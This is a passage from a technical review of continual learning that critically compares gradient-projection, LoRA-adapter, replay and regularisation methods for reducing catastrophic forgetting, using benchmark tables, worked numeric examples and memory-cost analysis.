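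To test the theory, Lanzillotta and colleagues projected updates away from the main eigenvectors of the old Hessians. On five rotated MNIST tasks with a learning rate of 0.00001, this method forgot about as little as GPM and orthogonal gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights moved almost seven times as far, and both the Hessian method and orthogonal gradient descent forgot about as much as plain training, while GPM still forgot little. Methods that rely on the curvature at the old solution therefore fail when training moves too far from it. Freezing a column protects what it has learned however far the new weights move.

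They also tried the Hessian projection on larger networks at a low learning rate. On twenty CIFAR-100 tasks, protecting 20 directions per task cut a vision transformer's average forgetting from 25 to 11 points, though results varied widely between runs.

Freezing a weight removes the part of each update that lies along that weight's axis. This usually leaves less capacity for new tasks than projecting out only the directions that affect the old task. Suppose a linear model's old task has the single input $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its output depends on both weights, so freezing every weight it uses leaves nothing for a new task. Projection blocks updates only along $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the model can still learn along $(0.8, -0.6)$. With 100 weights and one old input that has no zeros, projection leaves 99 free directions and freezing leaves none. PackNet avoids this extreme by pruning before it freezes, so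 that the old task depends on fewer weights.

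## Low-rank subspaces in pretrained and language models

A pretrained model has broad abilities before its first fine-tuning task, and fine-tuning can damage them. Most of the methods so far protect earlier tasks using measurements from those tasks' data, such as their inputs, gradients or Fisher information. People who fine-tune a model usually can't do this for pretraining because they don't have its original training data.

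Forgetting in these models can therefore mean losing accuracy on a task learned earlier in the sequence or losing abilities the model had before the sequence began. BWT measures only the first kind of loss, and a method can prevent either kind without preventing the other.

### What a LoRA adapter changes

LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains the product of two thin matrices:

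$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

The $r$ rows of $A$ pick out $r$ directions in the layer's input, and $B$ turns the resulting $r$ numbers into a change in the output. The rank $r$ is small, often between 4 and 64. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour does not change until training begins. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

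Freezing the base guarantees that removing the adapter restores the original model, but it protects nothing while the adapter is in use. If a second task adds its own adapter and both stay active, the output on an old input $a$ becomes

$$W_0a + B_1A_1a + B_2A_2a.$$

The last term is interference, and ordinary training on the second task does nothing to keep it small. The same term appears for any other input, so it can also damage pretrained abilities. Training the first adapter on the second task, instead of adding a new one, overwrites $B_1A_1$ directly.

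Using a separate adapter for each task, with only one active at a time, prevents forgetting of earlier tasks. As with progressive networks, this requires a way to choose the right adapter for each input.

### Keeping adapters apart: O-LoRA and InfLoRA

O-LoRA, which Xiao Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, freezes the old adapters and penalises overlap between them and the new one. Liu, Fang and He (2026), in *CoDe-LoRA*, write the goal as

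$$A_iA_t^{\top} = 0 \quad \text{for every earlier task } i.$$

The new adapter then responds to different input directions than the old adapters do. But the answer to an old input $a$ stays the same only if $B_tA_ta = 0$, and this condition doesn't depend on the old adapters. Suppose $A_1 = (1, 0)$, $A_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a = (0.8, 0.6)$. The adapters are perpendicular, but $A_2a = 0.6$, so the new adapter can still change the answer.

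Perpendicular adapters offer some protection because training moves the rows of $A$ along combinations of the task's inputs. But a rank-8 adapter can represent at most eight directions, and the inputs may span many more. O-LoRA also has no specific protection for pretrained abilities, since its penalty applies only between adapters.

InfLoRA (Liang and Li, 2024) chooses $A_t$ before training so that it is perpendicular to the main directions of the old inputs. It stores these directions much as GPM does. Like NESS, it then keeps $A_t$ fixed and trains only $B_t$, so the output for an old input $a$ cannot change if $A_ta = 0$. This guarantee covers only the stored directions, so it does not extend to pretraining data.

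The table compares average accuracy after the last task in two studies. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results for T5-Large, and *Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025) uses Llama-2-7B-chat. Both models were released before 2025. The short benchmark contains text classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and judging the sentiment of reviews. The long one has fifteen tasks, and SuperNI includes dialogue and summarisation.

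| Method | T5: short | T5: long | Llama-2: short | Llama-2: long | Llama-2: SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter, trained in sequence | 43.7 | 1.6 | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| A new adapter per task, all active | 66.4 | 61.2 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 23.8 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 | 77.2 | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| InfLoRA | – | – | 79.6 | 69.8 | 19.3 |
| EWC | 50.3 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 | – | – | – |
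| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 45.2 |

O-LoRA beats a single adapter by 32 points on the short benchmark with T5 but by only 1.2 points with Llama-2. On the long benchmark, it leads by 68 points with T5 and 4.8 with Llama-2. The single T5 adapter's accuracy of 1.6% is far below chance for classification tasks, so the model had presumably stopped producing valid labels. The large gains on T5 therefore reflect the collapse of that baseline more than the value of perpendicular adapters.

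InfLoRA did better than O-LoRA on the short benchmark but worse than plain LoRA on SuperNI. Qiao and Mahdavi attribute the SuperNI result to InfLoRA's manually set threshold for how many input directions to protect.

The T5 scores for EWC and replay are also weak evidence. Liu and colleagues list the same numbers, so both papers appear to rely on one earlier set of runs. Replay did better in the Llama-2 comparison. SAPT-LoRA, which trains on generated examples of old tasks, scored 81.1% on the short benchmark, 81.9% on the long one and 50.9% on SuperNI, higher than every other continual learning method on each.

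### Protecting the strongest directions of the base weights

When the pretraining data is unavailable, a method can look for important directions in the weights instead. The SVD of a weight matrix, $W_0 = \sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top}$, shows which input directions $v_i$ the layer amplifies most and which output directions $u_i$ they produce. Two recent methods assume that the directions with the largest singular values encode the knowledge most worth keeping.

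OPLoRA, from Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, removes the top $k$ directions from both sides of an adapter:

$$\Delta W = (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\,BA\,(I - V_kV_k^{\top}).$$

Because $V_k^{\top}V_k$ is the identity, $\Delta W v_i = 0$ for each protected direction, so the new matrix still maps $v_i$ to $\sigma_iu_i$. Projecting only on the output side would not guarantee this, since the update could still change the output for $v_i$ along the other output directions.

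Suppose $W_0$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and we protect the first direction. OPLoRA may then change only the bottom-right entry. If that entry falls to 0.9, the input $(1, 0)$ still gives $(10, 0)$, but the input $(1, 1)$ now gives $(10, 0.9)$ instead of $(10, 1)$. OPLoRA guarantees unchanged outputs only for inputs that lie entirely within the protected directions, and few real inputs do. With 128 protected directions out of 4,096, a random input would have about 3% of its squared length inside them, although real inputs may have more.

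Xiong and Xie tested how well models retained pretrained abilities after a single round of fine-tuning, not a sequence of tasks. The averages below cover three tests outside the fine-tuning domain. For example, the models trained on maths answered science and social reasoning questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Model | Plain LoRA | OPLoRA ($k = 128$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | Llama-2 7B | 30.8 | 31.3 |
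| Commonsense reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5 | 49.9 |
| Maths | Llama-2 7B | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Code | Llama-2 7B | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| Code | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3 | 60.7 |

OPLoRA scored higher every time, but usually by less than a point. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs and no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much there was to forget. OPLoRA's accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks was generally at least as good as LoRA's, but training took about 19% longer in the one timed comparison.

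The paper also finds that adapters with a smaller share of their update in the top directions retain more. It measured that share in a single matrix in the model's first layer and compared only six methods. PiSSA, which trains the top directions, had the largest share and retained least. But after commonsense training on Llama-2, PiSSA did badly even on the tasks it was trained on, so its low retention may be partly due to failed training.

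### Training everything else: orthogonal subspace fine-tuning

Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT), from Nayak and colleagues, also freezes the strongest directions but trains all the remaining ones instead of a small adapter. It recalculates the SVD before each task, so it protects new knowledge that has become part of the strongest directions. Its storage does not grow with the number of tasks.

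The method protects more directions in layers whose outputs closely resemble their inputs, on the assumption that these layers carry features the whole network needs. It can measure the resemblance on a small sample from the previous task or follow a preset schedule that needs no old data.

The paper's formula for the projected gradient is weaker than OPLoRA's:

$$G' = G - U_kU_k^{\top}\,G\,V_kV_k^{\top}.$$

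If every entry of $G$ is 1 in the two-by-two example, this removes only the top-left entry. A step of 0.1 then changes the output on $(1, 0)$ from $(10, 0)$ to $(10, -0.1)$. The implementation avoids this change by projecting the gradients of the two trainable factors separately. But it projects the gradients before the optimiser computes the step, so Adam could turn the step back towards protected directions, as it can with other projection methods.

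A layer barely amplifies a direction with a small singular value, but inputs from old tasks may still have a component along it. Nayak and colleagues found that in one layer of Granite 8B, an IBM language model, old-task inputs had most of their strength along the directions with the largest singular values. However, removing the weakest 10% of directions from the model's attention key matrices lowered the average benchmark score in 9 of 12 cases, so those directions were not simply spare capacity.

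With T5-Large, OSFT scored 75.9% on the short benchmark and 71.3% on the long one, compared with O-LoRA's 75.8% and 69.6%. Its advantage was larger on TRACE with Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Method on TRACE | Accuracy | BWT | Learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 23.0 | −8.3 | 30.3 |
| Plain LoRA | 9.2 | −24.6 | 30.7 |
| O-LoRA | 41.3 | −6.2 | 46.7 |
| OSFT | 48.4 | −7.1 | 54.6 |
| Joint training | 52.3 | – | – |
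| A separate model per task | 57.6 | – | 57.6 |

Learning accuracy, calculated here from the other two columns, explains the result. OSFT forgot slightly more than O-LoRA, but its learning accuracy was about eight points higher, probably because it trains far more weights. The abstract describes OSFT's forgetting as near-negligible, but a BWT of −7.1 points does not support that description.

Nayak and colleagues also compared the model's general abilities before and after the eight tasks.

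| Test | Before | After OSFT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| GSM8K (word problems in arithmetic) | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 | 34.2 |
| TyDi QA (questions in several languages) | 23.5 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70.5 | 76.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.2 | 77.6 |

The model lost 70% of its GSM8K score even though its largest singular directions were protected. The paper attributes such losses to training without worked reasoning steps. Instruction-following held up better, with answers more helpful than the original model's in 24% of comparisons and less helpful in 20%. Answers from a model trained with replay of earlier TRACE tasks were less helpful in 72%. This replay preserves performance on earlier tasks but includes no pretraining data.

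### When a penalty on overlap makes no difference

*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) compared O-LoRA with plain LoRA on ten Split CIFAR-100 tasks, using a vision transformer and rank-8 adapters. Average forgetting over five seeds was 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% with plain LoRA, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.73$). Given the uncertainty, O-LoRA could still reduce forgetting by about four percentage points.

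Steele explains the result by the tasks' gradient subspaces already being about 60 degrees apart without the penalty. But the O-LoRA penalty, as he applied it, increased the angle by only about half a degree, from 1.05 to 1.06 radians, so the experiment does not show what would have happened at 90 degrees. Tasks can still interfere at 60 degrees, because a direction at that angle to another has a quarter of its squared length along it.

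Other changes had larger effects in the same experiment. Adding EWC to LoRA cut forgetting to 9.0%, reducing the rank from 8 to 4 cut it to 8.6%, and using a separate adapter for each task eliminated it and reached 98.4% accuracy. The difference between ranks 8 and 4 is almost five points and unlikely to be chance, although Steele describes forgetting as approximately independent of rank. Biderman and colleagues had reported in 2024 that higher-rank adapters led to more forgetting during instruction tuning.

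The paper's main claim is a formula for forgetting based on the smallest principal angle between two tasks' gradient subspaces:

$$F = \alpha(1 - \cos^2\theta_{\min}) + \beta.$$

On synthetic tasks, the best fit was $\alpha = 1.93$ and $\beta = -0.07$. With these values, predicted forgetting rises from about zero at 0 degrees to 1.38 at 60 degrees and 1.86 at 90 degrees. This contradicts the rationale for orthogonal methods, which is that perpendicular tasks interfere least. If the formula were right, a method that increased the angle between adapters would make forgetting worse.

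The derivation does not support that direction. It starts from a bound on forgetting that contains $\cos\theta_{\min}$ and so falls as the angle grows, but then replaces it with a term that rises with the angle, which does not follow. Steele acknowledges that the sign looks odd and says it comes from the data, because more diverse tasks were also easier to forget in his experiments.

His real-image data are also inconclusive. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks, the correlation between the formula's separation term and forgetting was −0.507, so forgetting tended to be lower when tasks were further apart. An analysis by layer gave +0.525, and he attributes the disagreement to differences in task difficulty. With only 8 to 10 pairs, neither correlation is reliable. The correlation of 0.994 on synthetic tasks is hard to interpret because he explains how he generated the gradients but not how he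 obtained forgetting from them.

### The orthogonality dilemma

Strict projection makes related tasks harder to learn, and keeping adapters apart may have the same drawback, which Liu and colleagues call the orthogonality dilemma. To measure it, they take the update $\Delta W^*$ that a task would learn without restriction and calculate the share that lies in the subspace of earlier adapters:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\|\Delta W^*P\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W^*\|_F^2}.$$

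$P$ keeps only the part of the update in that subspace. If the update has components of 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside, $\rho_t$ is $9/25$, so strict orthogonality discards 36% of the update's squared length. Some of the discarded part may cause interference, but some may be useful knowledge that both tasks share.

One study tested O-LoRA on T5-Large with and without its penalty. The penalty reduced the overlapping share from 5.05–5.63% to 0.47–0.64%. Average accuracy on the next task, before any training on it, was 43.70% with the penalty and 49.45% without it. This is direct evidence that the penalty can reduce transfer, but it comes from one seed and one task order. The overlap was small even without the penalty. For comparison, random directions would give about 1–3% with rank-10 adapters and 1,024 input dimensions.

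The proposed remedy, CoDe-LoRA, trains a separate adapter for each task and a shared one for all tasks. For each task, it averages the frozen base model's representations of ten training examples to get a prototype. A new input goes to the adapter for the task with the most similar prototype, or to the shared adapter if no prototype is close enough. The method removes the part of each shared-adapter update that lies along output directions the adapter already uses.

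The ablation shows where the gains come from. The TRACE columns give BWT in brackets.

| Method | T5: short | T5: long | Llama-2-7B: TRACE | Qwen3.5-4B: long | Qwen3.5-4B: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 (−3.6) | 83.3 | 60.2 (−1.3) |
| Shared adapter only | 75.6 | 65.0 | 43.3 (−2.0) | 77.5 | 56.8 (−2.3) |
| Separate adapters only | 79.3 | 76.5 | 50.0 (0.0) | 84.9 | 64.2 (0.0) |
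| CoDe-LoRA | 80.4 | 79.1 | 50.1 (0.0) | 85.1 | 64.0 (0.0) |

Most of the improvement comes from isolating tasks more completely in separate adapters. The shared adapter, which is meant to answer the objection that isolation prevents sharing, does no better than O-LoRA when used alone and adds nothing on TRACE. The method works well here because the datasets are easy to tell apart, and Liu and colleagues warn that routing may fail when tasks overlap.

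There is also less forgetting to prevent with the newer model. On the long benchmark, the accuracies of O-LoRA and CoDe-LoRA differed by almost ten points on T5 but by no more than two on Qwen3.5-4B. CoDe-LoRA's adapters have 1.28% as many parameters as the T5 backbone after four tasks and 4.80% as many after fifteen. Testing takes about 1.4 times as long with CoDe-LoRA as with O-LoRA.

### Do a few strong directions cause the damage?

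Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* that a few singular values dominate a typical LoRA update, and that this imbalance grows during training. They argue that such an update damages old knowledge more and is also easier for later tasks to disrupt.

An update with singular values 5, 1, 1 and 1 can change the output on an input of length one by as much as 5. A balanced update with the same total squared size has four singular values of 2.65, so its worst case is about half as large. For inputs in random directions, the average squared change in output is the same for both updates. Balance helps when old inputs line up with the dominant direction, which may be common, since Peng and colleagues found that updates align with high-curvature directions.

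To test the idea, Gu and colleagues trained one adapter per task and added the adapters together. The combined model kept more of its accuracy when they first replaced each adapter's singular values with their mean. But this also reduces the adapter's total squared size, from 28 to 16 in the example, where the mean is 2, so some of the benefit may come from weaker updates. In a second experiment, they matched the size of the disturbances and again found that balanced adapters were more robust, which is better evidence for their account.

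EBLoRA writes each update as $sUV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ each have perpendicular unit vectors as columns. The single number $s$ sets all the singular values, so they must be equal. The method also keeps $U$ perpendicular to stored gradient directions from old tasks. The table shows results for LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, on six tasks in sequence.

| Version | Final accuracy | BWT | Accuracy on tasks not yet learned |
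|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 61.4 | −15.4 | 26.8 |
| O-LoRA | 64.1 | −11.1 | 27.0 |
| $U$ and $V$ perpendicular, free singular values | 68.1 | −7.1 | 30.6 |
| Equal singular values | 70.2 | −5.1 | 34.3 |
| Also perpendicular to old gradients | 72.1 | −2.6 | 34.0 |
| Complete EBLoRA | 72.8 | −2.0 | 34.6 |

Spectral balance helps, but less than the paper's title suggests. Most of the improvement appeared when the method changed only how it represented the update, before it required the singular values to be equal. Balance then added 2.1 points of accuracy, and avoiding old gradients added another 1.9.

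Balance had a clearer effect on pretrained ability. The last column gives accuracy on later tasks before the model trains on them. The original model averaged 34.8% on the five tasks after the first, so plain LoRA lost about eight points, while the balanced versions lost almost none. Imbalance here refers to the strength of directions in a weight update, not the capacity allocated to features in a layer's activations.

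### Merging into a single adapter

Storing an adapter for every task becomes expensive in long sequences. Qiao and Mahdavi instead merge each new adapter into one of fixed size. Their method, SLAO, proceeds as follows:

1. Train an adapter on the first task and use it as the merged adapter.
2. For task $i$, start $B$ at its value from the end of the previous task's training. Start $A$ from perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the previous $A$.
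3. Train both matrices on the new task.
4. Replace the merged $A$ with the new one, and move the merged $B$ part of the way towards the new $B$:
$$B_{\text{merge}} \leftarrow B_{\text{merge}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{i}}\,(B_i - B_{\text{merge}}).$$

After three tasks, the merged matrix is about $0.12B_1 + 0.30B_2 + 0.58B_3$. Earlier tasks have more influence than these coefficients alone give them, because each $B$ starts from the one before it.

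"Orthogonal" means something different in SLAO than in O-LoRA. SLAO makes the rows of $A$ perpendicular to each other but starts the new task in the same subspace as the old one. This makes sense for merging, because the old parts of $B$ have to work with the newest $A$. Qiao and Mahdavi found that $A$ was much more similar across tasks than $B$ was in separately trained adapters.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, SLAO scored 80.4% on the short benchmark, 74.8% on the long one and 37.2% on SuperNI, while O-LoRA scored 77.2%, 73.5% and 25.9%. When each task's adapter started from scratch, the merged adapter scored 65.7%, 59.6% and 31.1%. Starting the adapters close together probably keeps them compatible enough to average. The results do not support the idea that low-rank methods must keep tasks in separate subspaces.

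These tests measure performance only on the fine-tuning tasks, so they do not show whether SLAO preserves pretrained ability. SLAO's fixed rank also limits how many unrelated tasks one adapter can hold.

### An n-gram memory and the limits of representation drift

New knowledge can also go into a table outside the main weights. Wu (October 2026) tested this in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with a built-in memory for short token sequences. For each token, the model uses the preceding two- and three-token sequences to look up 16 rows of the table, then adds the result near the start of the network.

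Wu trained the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 examples per language. One version updated only the memory rows the new examples used. Another kept training a single LoRA adapter, and a third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the base weights. Drift is the relative change in the representation that enters the model's frozen output layer.

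| After seven tasks | N-gram memory | One LoRA adapter | Merged LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on general maths inputs | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Drift on general code inputs | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Drift on old tasks' inputs | 39% | 38% | 30% |
| Average rise in loss on old tasks | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |
| Accuracy over the seven tasks | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| General maths accuracy (55.5% before) | 53.1% | 25.0% | 73.4% |
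| General code accuracy (79.7% before) | 85.9% | 81.3% | 85.9% |

Updating the memory changed the model's general representations least, and drift on maths stayed near 25% from the first task onwards. But the memory forgot earlier languages about as much as the single adapter did, measured by loss. It also learned less. In Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right just after training, compared with 31 or 32 for the LoRA versions. The methods were not matched for capacity, as the memory trained about 16 million values per task and the full LoRA adapter had 2.79 billion parameters.

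If training has not changed any of the table rows that an input uses, the model's output on that input stays exactly the same. General maths and code rarely use the rows that the language tasks change, which helps preserve the model's performance on them. The language tasks share rows with each other, including those for the fixed text of the prompt, so training on later languages overwrites what the model stored for earlier ones.

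Drift on general inputs is therefore a poor proxy for forgetting of earlier tasks. Drift on the earlier tasks' own inputs was a much better proxy. Its rank correlation with the rise in loss was 0.85 over 18 combinations of task and method, and 0.71 in a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B. This makes sense because, when the output layer is frozen, a task's loss can change only if the representations of its own inputs change.

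The correlation between drift and forgetting partly reflects differences between tasks, since earlier languages had more time both to drift and to be forgotten. Within individual tasks, drift predicted forgetting less reliably. Merged adapters drifted least on all six earlier languages but had the smallest rise in loss on only four. The size of the drift also doesn't show its direction, and only some directions change the model's answer. Measuring drift requires old inputs and a record of their earlier representations, and if those inputs are labelled, one could simply test the model on them.

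General drift is not a reliable measure of lost pretrained ability either. The merged adapters changed maths representations by 64%, yet accuracy rose by 18 points. Many of these changes were in formatting. The number of answers the grading program could not read fell from 56 to 33 with merged adapters and rose to 96 with the single adapter. Wu used one seed and one task order, so the differences between methods are less certain than the evidence that representations can drift without performance falling.

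## How the methods compare under common conditions

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with others. Researchers know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it well. Studies in which researchers with less at stake run many methods in the same code are a better guide to how the families of methods rank. In these studies, the ranking depends mostly on whether the model is given the task's identity at test time.

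### Early comparisons on handwritten digits

van de Ven and Tolias ran the same small networks through all three test settings, with twenty random seeds per method. They had proposed a replay method of their own the year before but left it out of this test.

| Accuracy (%) | Split MNIST: task-incremental | Split MNIST: domain-incremental | Split MNIST: class-incremental | Permuted MNIST: task-incremental | Permuted MNIST: class-incremental |
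|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 25.0 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 94.8 | 29.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 69.8 | 22.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
| iCaRL (2,000 stored images) | – | – | 94.6 | – | 94.9 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 |

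iCaRL replays its stored images and assigns a test image to the class whose stored examples have the closest average features.

On Split MNIST, the weight penalties recovered almost all the lost accuracy when the network was given the task identity, gained five or six points in the domain-incremental setting, and gained nothing in the class-incremental setting. Learning without Forgetting beat them in all three settings. But on permuted MNIST with the task identity given, it did worse than training with no protection against forgetting, because shuffling the pixels leaves the new images unrelated to the old ones. Only replay worked in every setting on both benchmarks. Digits are easy to generate, though, so the replay scores probably overstate how well replaying generated images would work on photographs.

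Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, asked whether simple baselines could do as well. Their replay method stores random old images and fills half of every training batch with them. They gave it the same amount of memory as online EWC, which keeps an importance and an old value for every weight. For their Split MNIST network, that is

$$2 \times (1{,}024 \times 400 + 400 \times 400) = 1{,}139{,}200$$

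numbers, or about 1,100 images of 1,024 pixels. Storing each pixel in one byte instead of four makes room for 4,400.

| Split MNIST accuracy (%), ten runs | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with Adam | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent | 98.0 | 63.2 | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuning with Adagrad | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| Equal penalty on every weight | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
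| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| Replay, 1,100 images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Replay, 4,400 images | 99.6 | 97.1 | 95.6 |
| Joint training | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

Adagrad is an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. For the same gradient, a weight whose sum is 100 moves one tenth as far as a weight whose sum is 1. Weights that built up large sums on old tasks therefore move less on new ones, much as they do under EWC, but Adagrad has no penalty to calculate or tune.

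EWC scored four points higher than fine-tuning with Adam, but fine-tuning with either of the other optimisers did just as well as EWC without protecting any weights. EWC's gain over Adam therefore doesn't show that protecting important weights helps. The choice of optimiser cannot explain replay's lead over EWC, which was 36 points in the domain-incremental setting and 71 in the class-incremental setting.

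### Nineteen methods in one library

LibContinual, which Li and colleagues released in December 2025, runs 19 methods from five families in the same codebase. They first reproduced published results with five seeds, and most of their scores were within two points of the originals. On task-incremental Split CIFAR-100, GPM reached 74.4% and TRGP 78.2%, both higher than their published scores. TRGP's lead over GPM was almost four points, up from two in the published results.

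Li and colleagues then tested class-incremental learning under harder conditions. In one experiment, each network saw the data only once, in batches of ten. Another divided the 5-Datasets benchmark into tasks in two ways, with each task containing either one whole dataset or a random selection from all 50 classes. In the random version, a handwritten 7 might share a task with dogs and aeroplanes.

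| Final accuracy (%) | Family | One pass: CIFAR-10 | One pass: CIFAR-100 | One pass: TinyImageNet | One dataset per task | Classes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Weight penalty | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Output penalty | 26.6 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| GPM | Projection | 29.2 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| TRGP | Projection with task-specific scaling | 27.1 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
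| API | Projection with expansion | 26.7 | 12.9 | 1.7 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| BiC | Replay | 27.6 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 51.6 | 47.5 |
| iCaRL | Replay | 42.8 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| ER-ACE | Replay | 48.4 | 24.7 | 20.6 | 85.9 | 82.7 |
| InfLoRA | Pretrained, low-rank adapters | 86.7 | 83.0 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 57.1 |
| RanPAC | Pretrained, frozen features | 94.4 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 58.0 |

RanPAC passes frozen features through a fixed random layer and classifies the result by comparing it with a prototype of each class. This "random projection" is unrelated to protecting the directions that earlier tasks rely on.

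Networks that started from random weights learned little in one pass through the data. EWC scored exactly at chance on CIFAR-10. GPM beat three replay methods on CIFAR-100 but fell below EWC on TinyImageNet. InfLoRA and RanPAC, which start from pretrained networks, scored above 80% on all three benchmarks, so pretraining made far more difference than the choice between projection and replay.

Projection can outperform replay even after a single pass through the data. On domain-incremental permuted MNIST, Saha and colleagues found that GPM, a projection method, scored 91.7% after one pass per task, compared with 90.6% for replay. After five passes, GPM scored 93.9%. Replay dropped to 87.2%, presumably because longer training on each new task moves the weights further from the old solutions.

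Scores on 5-Datasets depend heavily on whether the method is given the task label. In the 2021 GPM experiments, which provided the label, GPM scored 91%, EWC 89% and replay 88%. In LibContinual's version, which did not, GPM scored 70%, EWC 26% and the best replay methods more than 80%. GPM's lead over EWC was much larger without the label, but the best replay methods outperformed both. The networks and training also differed, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 60 points for EWC.

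TRGP and GPM also switched rank on 5-Datasets, where TRGP was about two points ahead when the model was given the task label and nine behind when it wasn't. This is unsurprising, since TRGP relies on the label to choose its scaling matrices.

InfLoRA lost 27 points and RanPAC lost 29 when the classes were shuffled. Li and colleagues argue that such methods exploit the similarity of the classes within a task. Another likely cause is that shuffling puts easily confused classes, such as a handwritten 3 and 8, into different tasks. A model without stored examples then never sees them together, a problem Lesort and colleagues described. iCaRL and ER-ACE, which keep examples of both classes, changed by three points or less. This explanation doesn't fit every result, since Learning without Forgetting gained 15 points and two other replay methods lost 12 and 17.

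### What the stored information costs

On Split CIFAR-100, the replay buffer in the 2021 GPM experiments held 2,000 images. GPM itself stored directions, each containing one number for every input to its layer.

| Layer | Inputs | Directions after ten tasks | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 48 | 22 | 1,056 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 417 | 240,192 |
| Convolution 3 | 512 | 473 | 242,176 |
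| Fully connected 1 | 1,024 | 769 | 787,456 |
| Fully connected 2 | 2,048 | 1,012 | 2,072,576 |
| Total | | | 3,343,456 |

GPM normally needs about twice as much memory as the buffer, although it stores only about half as many numbers. The buffer holds 6.1 million pixel values, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 per CIFAR image. Each pixel value fits in one byte, while each entry in a GPM direction normally takes four.

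| Stored after ten tasks | Numbers | Size | Images that would fit in the same space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 6.1 million | 6.1 MB | 2,000 |
| GPM directions | 3.3 million | 13.4 MB | 4,350 |
| Online EWC: old weights and their importance | 13.0 million | 52.0 MB | 16,900 |

If replay had been given as much memory as GPM used, it could have kept about 43 images per class instead of 20. GPM beat replay by 0.8 points in that experiment, so the extra images might well have closed the gap. The memory that online EWC used would be enough to store a third of the training set.

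Storing the directions at lower precision could save memory, as could compressing the images in the buffer. The comparison also depends on the size of the images and the width of the network's layers. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150,000 bytes uncompressed, so 13.4 MB would hold only 89 of them. However, a network for such images would usually have wider layers, and each direction would then take more memory too. Where privacy rules forbid keeping old images, GPM has the further advantage of not storing any.

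Li and colleagues count in bytes, but they assume that GPM fills every layer completely, which gives 23.4 MB for the same network rather than the 13.4 MB from the run above. Their figures for L2P, which trains small prompts for a frozen transformer, are inconsistent. The main text gives more than 440 MB, while the worked example in the appendix comes to 0.49 MB.

iCaRL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 35% with a 4 MB memory budget to 91.4% with 100 MB. At one byte per pixel value, 100 MB holds about 32,000 of the 50,000 training images, so training with that budget is close to joint training. WA, another replay method, reached only 82.3% with nearly the same memory. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.6% with 16 MB in addition to its pretrained network.

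### Does projection add anything to replay?

GPM scored 70.7% on MNIST digits learned one at a time, far above EWC, possibly because it also projects the updates to the shared head. The weights for a new digit can then change only along directions that old features do not occupy, so the network's output for that digit on old images stays near its starting value. A standard weight penalty does not ensure this.

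Substantial forgetting remained with GPM, whose BWT was −26 points, compared with −15 for the better of the two methods that replayed generated images. Saha and colleagues suggest combining GPM with a small replay buffer but did not test this.

Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces*, combined replay with a different geometric method. They multiply the features in the last hidden layer by

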